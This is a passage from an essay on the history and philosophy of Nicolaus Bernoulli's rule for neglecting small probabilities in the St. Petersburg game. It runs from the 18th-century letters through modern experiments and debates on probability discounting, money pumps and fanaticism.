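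Jakob proposed that magistrates set the cut-off for the courts. Buyers and sellers would then have a common rule, and a somewhat arbitrary cut-off would do little harm in the coin game because the price rises slowly as the cut-off is lowered. It would do more harm in a lottery, where an organiser could make a ticket legally worthless by printing one more, which would push each ticket's chance of winning below the cut-off.

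The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, agreed that there are usually no good theoretical reasons to choose one very small probability over another. But he did not think this should stop people from rounding such probabilities down to zero, because he saw no great harm in small errors about them. This is reasonable when the payouts are modest. In the St. Petersburg game, however, the payouts grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, so each outcome a player neglects lowers his expectation by as much as neglecting a win on the first toss would.

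### Working back from a refused price

Nicolaus derived his cut-off from the refusal to pay 20 coins instead of choosing a number himself. Neither Cramer nor Daniel objected to this in the surviving letters, but it leaves the price without an independent justification. If he had started from a refusal to pay 10 coins, his method would have given a price of 2, and a refusal to pay 100 would have given 3½. The refusal could also have another cause. By Daniel's rule, a man who owns 1,000 ducats also refuses to pay 20, although he ignores no probability. Deriving a cut-off from the refusal therefore assumes that small probabilities are the reason for it, which was the point in dispute.

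Repeating the method leads to an absurd result. If the game is worth 2½ coins, a sensible man will refuse to pay 3. By Nicolaus's reasoning, he must then think it impossible to win 3 coins or more, although the probability of this is 1/4. That leaves only the first two tosses, so the price falls to 1 coin. He will now refuse to pay 1½, so he must ignore every win except the smallest, and the price falls to half a coin, even though the game always pays at least 1.

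Nicolaus could reply that the man refuses to pay 20 coins because a large enough win is too improbable, but refuses to pay 3 simply because the game is worth less than that. The distinction is sensible, but to draw it Nicolaus would need to know which probabilities are small enough to ignore before he looks at what people refuse to pay.

His starting point also fits badly with his objection to Daniel, because the calculation depends on what one player is willing to pay rather than on what that player owes the other.

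### Tickets that are worthless one by one

In 1714 Nicolaus noted that his rule makes a ticket in a large lottery worth less than its share of the money. He did not consider what the tickets are worth together. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize of 1,000 coins, a single ticket has a 1/1,000 probability of winning, so its price is zero if the rule neglects probabilities of 1/100 or less. Ten tickets together are also worth nothing, but eleven are worth 11 coins, and all 1,000 are worth 1,000 coins because their owner is certain to win.

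If the organiser sells the tickets one at a time at this price, each sale is fair under the rule, but he receives nothing and has to pay out 1,000 coins. This conflicts with the principle behind Nicolaus's work on contracts, that each party should receive as much as it gives. Pricing by expectation avoids this problem, since each ticket then costs 1 coin and the prices add up to the prize.

No one in the correspondence raised this difficulty. Neugebauer comes close when he remarks that a related idea, that very improbable events are physically impossible, lacks "the additivity property". Buffon accepted part of the consequence. He said that a man with one ticket in a lottery with a single prize and 10,000 blanks has no hope worth counting, and offered to bet that such a man, playing every day, would die before he won. That may be good advice for the buyer, but it does not help the organiser,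 who must pay the prize to one of the ticket holders.

Buffon's trial with the child shows the same problem in the St. Petersburg game. The 2,048 games paid 10,057 écus. Only 68 of them, about one in 30, paid 32 écus or more, but they accounted for just over half of the money. A seller charging 2½ écus a game would have received 5,120 écus, for a net loss of 4,937. If each game had a different buyer, every buyer could have called a win of 32 écus morally impossible, while the seller could be almost certain of paying it many times.

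### What people bid for shortened games

Neugebauer tested whether people ignore the improbable wins by offering them games that stop at an announced maximum payout. He reasoned that if people ignore probabilities below some point, they should not bid more when a higher maximum adds only wins less probable than that. In his first reported experiment, at Hanover in 2007, groups of 22 to 47 economics students bid for games with a maximum of 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros or with no maximum. Each game went to the highest bidder, who paid the second-highest bid and played with his own money. The median bids were between 1.50 and about 2 euros and did not differ significantly between the groups.

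He then surveyed 361 people, mostly students, in a university restaurant to find the point where bids stop rising. The median bid was 1 euro for a maximum payout of 10 euros, 2 euros for a maximum of 16, and 3 euros for each maximum of 32, 50, 100 and 1,000. These bids were hypothetical, and when the interviewers offered the game for 5 euros, only 19 of the 99 people who had bid at least that much bought it.

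A further auction, with more than 230 students in Granada, used real money again. The expectation in the table follows from Condorcet's formula.

| Maximum payout (euros) | Expectation | Bidders | Median bid | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.00 | 40 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| 32 | 3.50 | 44 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 59 | 1.50 | 2.09 |
| 128 | 4.50 | 28 | 1.94 | 2.16 |
| 1,024 | 6.00 | 62 | 2.00 | 2.12 |

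Bids rose when the maximum went from 16 to 32 euros, but Neugebauer found no significant rise after that. He concluded that people behave as if probabilities below 1/32 were zero, as Nicolaus had supposed. The bidders might instead have had no use for more than 32 euros, or doubted whether the experimenter could pay more, but he reasonably found both explanations implausible.

A smoothly declining value of money is a more serious rival explanation. Under Cramer's square-root rule, the game is worth 2.50 euros with a maximum of 32 and 2.84 with a maximum of 1,024. If a bidder applies Daniel's logarithm to the payouts alone, leaving out his existing wealth, the values are 1.96 and 2.00. Both calculations include every probability, yet they predict almost no rise. By Neugebauer's own figures, comparing these two groups had only a 38 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one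 Cramer's rule predicts. He reached a higher figure by combining several comparisons as if they were independent, although they all used the same 62 students.

The bids do count against plain expectation, which predicts a rise of 2.50 euros. They also count against Daniel's rule in its full form, under which someone with 100 euros should value the longer game about 1 euro higher. But neglect of small probabilities cannot fully explain the low bids. In the 16-euro game, no payout has a probability below 1/16, yet the median bid was little more than a third of the expectation. Neugebauer accepts that dislike of risk or of losses also contributes. He cites an experiment by James Cox and colleagues in which most of 30 people refused to play games of one to nine tosses priced at 25 cents below their expectation.

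All these experiments measure what buyers do, so they cannot establish a just price. Neugebauer did not test sellers, and he expects their limit to differ. He quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore a small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but not a small chance of a great disaster. In the St. Petersburg game, the run of tails that makes B's fortune also ruins A, so A has good reason to count cases that B ignores.

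## From the letters to "Nicolausian discounting"

Montmort's book and Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper both showed that Nicolaus had devised the problem, but Daniel did not mention his cousin's rule. In 1975 Otto Spiess published the surviving exchange in the third volume of Jakob Bernoulli's collected works, including the letters of 1714, 1728 and 1732 in which Nicolaus stated the neglect rule and calculated with it. Pulskamp's English translation followed in 1999, according to Neugebauer.

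Even recent writers have relied on the older printed sources. Salov (2014), in *"The Gibbon of Math History". Who Invented the St. Petersburg Paradox?*, set out to correct a well-known textbook that seemed to credit the problem to Daniel and his brother. He showed from Montmort's book and Daniel's paper that their cousin Nicolaus had posed it. Nicolaus put the problem to Daniel in a letter of October 1728, but Salov could not date that letter.

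Other writers proposed similar rules without mentioning Nicolaus. Neugebauer gives two examples, the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert in 1764 and the philosopher Samuel Gorovitz in 1979. Both thought a probability of 1/128 was small enough to ignore in this game. That limit gives a price of 3 coins.

### Why the infinite price was a paradox

Gérard Jorland wrote in a 1987 history of the problem that "the paradox in the St. Petersburg problem is that there is a paradox", a remark that Teira quotes. An infinite expectation contradicts no theorem, and it is paradoxical only to someone who believes that the expectation must also be a reasonable price. The Russian mathematician Alexandr Khinchin made a similar point in 1925, in a paper that Salov translates in part. He saw no mathematical paradox in the game, and at most a sign that expectation does not always match the everyday ideas people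 connect with it.

Teira explains why Nicolaus believed this. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto compared games to insurance contracts. He held that the insurer's share of the profits must be proportional to the risk, but he left the exact figure to the parties' judgment. Huygens replaced that judgment with a calculation that fixed the just price. According to Teira, the St. Petersburg game raised doubts about whether Huygens's rule applied generally, because the rule gave a just price that no reasonable person would pay.

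Teira's evidence for a direct line from Soto to Pascal is suggestive but not conclusive, consisting mainly of shared vocabulary and the wide circulation of Soto's treatise. The evidence about Nicolaus is stronger. In his 1709 thesis, he relied on Hugo Grotius for the law of marine insurance, and Grotius held that the price should follow the common estimate. This helps explain why Nicolaus started in 1728 from a sensible man's refusal to pay 20 coins. In the legal tradition, what people commonly think a thing is worth is evidence of its just price.

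Neugebauer cites Jacques Dutka's 1988 history for Nicolaus's correspondence with Leibniz about converging and diverging series in 1712 and 1713, so Nicolaus was already thinking about such series around the time he posed the problem. He also cites Jorland's history for Pierre-Simon Laplace's later result that a risk's moral expectation approaches its ordinary expectation as a person divides the risk into more and more independent parts. An insurer with many small risks can therefore price them by expectation even if he accepts Daniel's theory.

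### Monton's rule for one person

The philosopher Bradley Monton gave the neglect rule its modern name, "Nicolausian discounting", in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. Most decision theorists hold that a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Daniel's moral expectation is an early version of this. Monton defines Nicolausian discounting as the view that "small probabilities should be discounted down to zero before maximizing expected utility".

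Monton took the name "Nicolausian discounting" from the 1714 letter, but he applies the rule to what a single person should choose, which was Daniel's question, not Nicolaus's.

Monton argues that people who always maximize expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He adds that a person lives only once, and so has good reason to avoid an action that will probably make his life go badly. The research organisation Rethink Priorities quotes this passage in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* and illustrates the idea with a choice between a certain gain of 990 and a gamble with a 1/1,000 chance of winning a million and otherwise a loss of 10. The gamble has a slightly higher expectation, 990.01, and someone who could take it millions of times would come out ahead, but someone who takes it once will almost certainly lose.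 Nicolaus had made much the same point to Cramer when he wrote that a player who pays 20 coins is morally certain to lose.

### Days of life and a price of 25 coins

Daniel's logarithm already gives a low price for the game when it pays in money, so the money version is a weak test of the neglect rule. A game that pays in days of happy life is a harder test, because it is less obvious that a person's millionth extra day is worth less than the first. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) doubt that the value of additional happy years has an upper limit. If every day counts equally, the game's expected utility is infinite and Daniel's logarithm doesn't solve the problem.

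Monton's own cut-off is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 50th toss has a probability of about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion and the 51st about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion, so he counts only the first 50 tosses, which makes the game worth 25 days. If he values money in proportion to its amount, the version played for money is worth 25 coins, more than the 20 that Nicolaus said no sensible person would pay. A player who pays 25 coins loses money 31 times out of 32.

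Combining Monton's cut-off with Daniel's logarithm would lower the price to about 6 ducats for a player with 1,000 ducats. But the logarithm alone gives the same price to within a millionth of a ducat, so a cut-off this low does not help explain why people refuse to pay 20 coins.

The neglect rule also gives little protection against the kind of outcome Monton warns about, because it lets someone give up a certain good for a chance just above the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 exchanges the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night. Someone who values each year equally and uses Monton's cut-off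 will stop sooner, but only after 35,214 exchanges, when the ticket has about one chance in 2 quadrillion of working, so he too will almost certainly die that night. With a cut-off of 1/100 he stops after 4,602 exchanges and has a 1 percent chance of surviving.

If a rule guides only one person's choices, that person can set the cut-off himself, within reason, much as he can have his own tastes, but a fair price cannot depend on such a choice. If A uses Monton's cut-off and B ignores probabilities below 1/32, A values the game at 25 coins and B at 2½. Both may be choosing sensibly, but a judge has no single price to impose on them.

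### Outcomes, states and tails

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) uses "probability discounting" for views on which people should ignore tiny probabilities in practical decisions. These views differ on exactly what to ignore.

Naive discounting ignores every outcome with a probability below the cut-off. In Rethink Priorities' account, it also scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 1. Nicolaus did not do this, so the cases he neglected in effect pay nothing.

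State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. Suppose an urn holds 200 numbered balls, and a player wins 1,000 coins if he draws number 1 or number 2. The probability of winning is 1/100, but each winning ball has a probability of only 1/200 of being drawn. With a cut-off of 1/150, he counts the win if he discounts outcomes but ignores it if he discounts states.

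Tail discounting ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends. Suppose a player treats a probability of 1/32 at each end of the St. Petersburg game as negligible. The upper end consists of all wins of 32 coins or more. The lower end is a part of the 1/2 probability of winning 1 coin, which leaves 15/32. If he removes both ends and rescales what is left, the price is

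(15 × 1 + 8 × 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 16)/30 = 79/30, or about 2.63 coins.

Rethink Priorities describes a different procedure, in which the player replaces the extreme outcomes with the most extreme one he still counts. Wins of 32 coins or more then count as wins of 16, and the price is 3 coins.

| Method | How the player treats wins of 32 coins or more | Price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1732 | counts them as paying nothing | 2.50 |
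| Naive discounting | removes them and rescales | 2.58 |
| Tail discounting by removal | removes them and the lowest 1/32, then rescales | 2.63 |
| Tail discounting by replacement | counts them as wins of 16 | 3.00 |

The choice of method makes little difference to this game, but it can decide whether another gamble has any value at all.

### Finely divided outcomes

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large limit. If the limit is 9,998, there are 10,000 equally likely results. The player can lose at most 1 dollar, and his expectation is 4,998.50 dollars. But naive discounting with a cut-off of 1/1,000 removes every result, since each has a probability of 1/10,000, leaving nothing from which to calculate a price.

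Pruss's remedy is tail discounting by replacement, with half the cut-off at each end. In this example, the player changes only the five lowest and the five highest results, and the value of the game stays at 4,998.50. The remedy also partly corrects a fault in Nicolaus's rule, under which the full St. Petersburg game was worth 2½ coins and a worse game of at most five tosses was worth 3½. If the player neglects 1/32 at each end, both games are worth 3 coins, so the better game is no longer valued below the worse one, though it is still not valued above it.

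Small chances also add up over time, so a person who repeatedly turns down a small chance of an enormous benefit may miss a benefit that he would almost certainly have received eventually. Pruss therefore suggests applying the rule to whole policies instead of single decisions. This works less well when the chances are spread across different people. In an example that Rethink Priorities takes from the philosopher Richard Chappell, a billion separate actions could each reduce by one in a billion the risk that an asteroid will destroy humanity. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody acts. The organiser of Nicolaus's lottery had a similar problem, because the tickets were valuable together even though each was worthless on its own.

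### Dominance and the money pump

One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. Rethink Priorities gives an example with two missiles, each with a one in a billion chance of destroying an asteroid. Whoever fires the first missile also receives a billion dollars if it succeeds, while the second brings no reward. The first option is plainly better, but someone who ignores the chance of success is indifferent between them.

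He could add a rule against choosing dominated options. That would not help him choose between a free launcher with a one in a billion chance of success and another with half that chance, if the two might succeed in different circumstances. To prefer the first, he has to compare the probabilities he has decided to ignore. If he can use them here, he needs a reason for ignoring them when the alternative is to do nothing.

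Another objection is that the neglect rule violates the axiom of independence, a standard assumption behind expected utility. Under this axiom, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a gamble that gives X with some probability to the same gamble with Y in its place. Let X be a 1/50 chance of 2,000 coins, and let Y be 10 coins for certain. A person who neglects probabilities of 1/100 or less values X at 40 coins and prefers it to Y. Now suppose that he receives X or Y only if a coin lands heads. His chance of winning the 2,000 coins falls to 1/100, which he ignores, so he now prefers the gamble on Y, which is worth 5 coins.

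A trader can exploit this with what philosophers call a money pump, a series of exchanges that each look attractive but together produce a sure loss:

1. The person starts with the promise of X if the coin lands heads.
2. Before the toss, he pays 1 coin to exchange it for the promise of Y.
3. If the coin lands heads, he pays another coin to exchange Y for X.

After heads he has paid 2 coins to get back what he had, and after tails he has paid 1 coin for nothing. Tail discounting leads to the same exchanges. He can avoid the loss by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. But he must then keep 10 coins when he could exchange them for something he values at 40. Kosonen examines this and other strategies, and describes the money pump as a difficult challenge for probability discounting.

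The example is also awkward for Nicolaus's own purpose. Under the neglect rule, the promise of X is priced at zero before the toss. After the toss, its price is either 40 coins or nothing, with equal probability. Huygens would have valued the promise at their average, 20 coins, and Nicolaus used the same step-by-step method for the die game in 1714. A judge who adopted the neglect rule could no longer divide the stakes of an interrupted game by working back one round at a time.

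### Cibinel's dilemma

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it ranks any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large good above any certain good. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares a charity that will certainly save a thousand lives with research that has a 1 in 10^18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so plain expectation favours it, but it is worth nothing under Monton's cut-off.

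Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that this advantage is hard to keep. In some lotteries every outcome is improbable, yet intuitively none should be ignored. Anyone who ignores small probabilities therefore needs a procedure for telling these lotteries apart from cases like Barrett's. According to Cibinel, the procedure will either give fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the orthodox theory or produce cyclic preferences.

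In the St. Petersburg game, a repair to the discounting rule can bring back fanatical verdicts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an online essay, suggests combining neighbouring outcomes into groups before discarding anything. This solves the problem in Pruss's game. But suppose a St. Petersburg player with a cut-off of 1/100 puts all wins of 32 coins or more into one group. The group has a probability of 1/32, so he must count it. Its average payout is infinite, so the game's price is infinite too.

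A person's preferences can form a circle if he compares options two at a time and ignores any difference between them that is too improbable. Suppose he draws one of 150 numbered balls and ignores chances below 1/100. Option A pays nothing. Option B pays 1 coin, but costs him 1,000 if he draws ball 1. Option C pays 2 coins, but costs him 1,000 if he draws ball 1 or ball 2. He prefers B to A because he ignores the 1/150 chance of drawing ball 1. He prefers C to B because C is much worse only if he draws ball 2, and he ignores that chance too. But he prefers A to C because the chance of drawing ball 1 or ball 2 is 1/75, which is too large to ignore.

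Tail discounting seems to avoid both results. It gives each gamble a single value, so preferences cannot form a circle, and a prize whose probability is below the cut-off has no influence. It does this by ignoring the extremes of every gamble, including gambles in which, on Cibinel's premise, no outcome should be ignored. If the highest number in Pruss's game paid 100 million dollars, that prize would add about 10,000 dollars to the expectation and nothing to the trimmed value.

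Beckstead and Thomas show that some drawback of this kind is unavoidable. A theory whose rankings are always transitive must be either reckless, which is nearly the same as fanatical, or timid. A timid theory sometimes permits a person to refuse any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in its probability. Tail discounting is timid, so at the cut-off the dying person would refuse the devil's next ticket even if it offered a billion times as many years instead of ten times as many.

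### Permission and poor evidence

A defender of discounting can make the weaker claim that people may ignore tiny probabilities but do not have to, which Rethink Priorities also considers. On this view, it is reasonable either to refuse Barrett's research project or to fund it. This makes the arbitrary cut-off less troubling, but anyone who does ignore tiny probabilities is still vulnerable to the money pump.

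Rethink Priorities prefers to defend ignoring small probabilities on the grounds that the evidence for them is poor. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in another dimension in return for a small payment. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell whether the chance that he is honest is one in a quadrillion or one in ten quadrillion. Ignoring a probability is easier to justify when it is this vague, and basing the cut-off on the quality of the evidence makes it less arbitrary.

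This is the more promising defence, but it does not cover the St. Petersburg game, where every probability follows exactly from the fairness of the coin. Rethink Priorities treats the game as a case of known chances, and it finds the objections to ignoring small probabilities most serious in such cases. A player in a real game would have only vague evidence about whether A could pay an enormous prize, but Nicolaus had set that doubt aside in his 1730 reply to Daniel.
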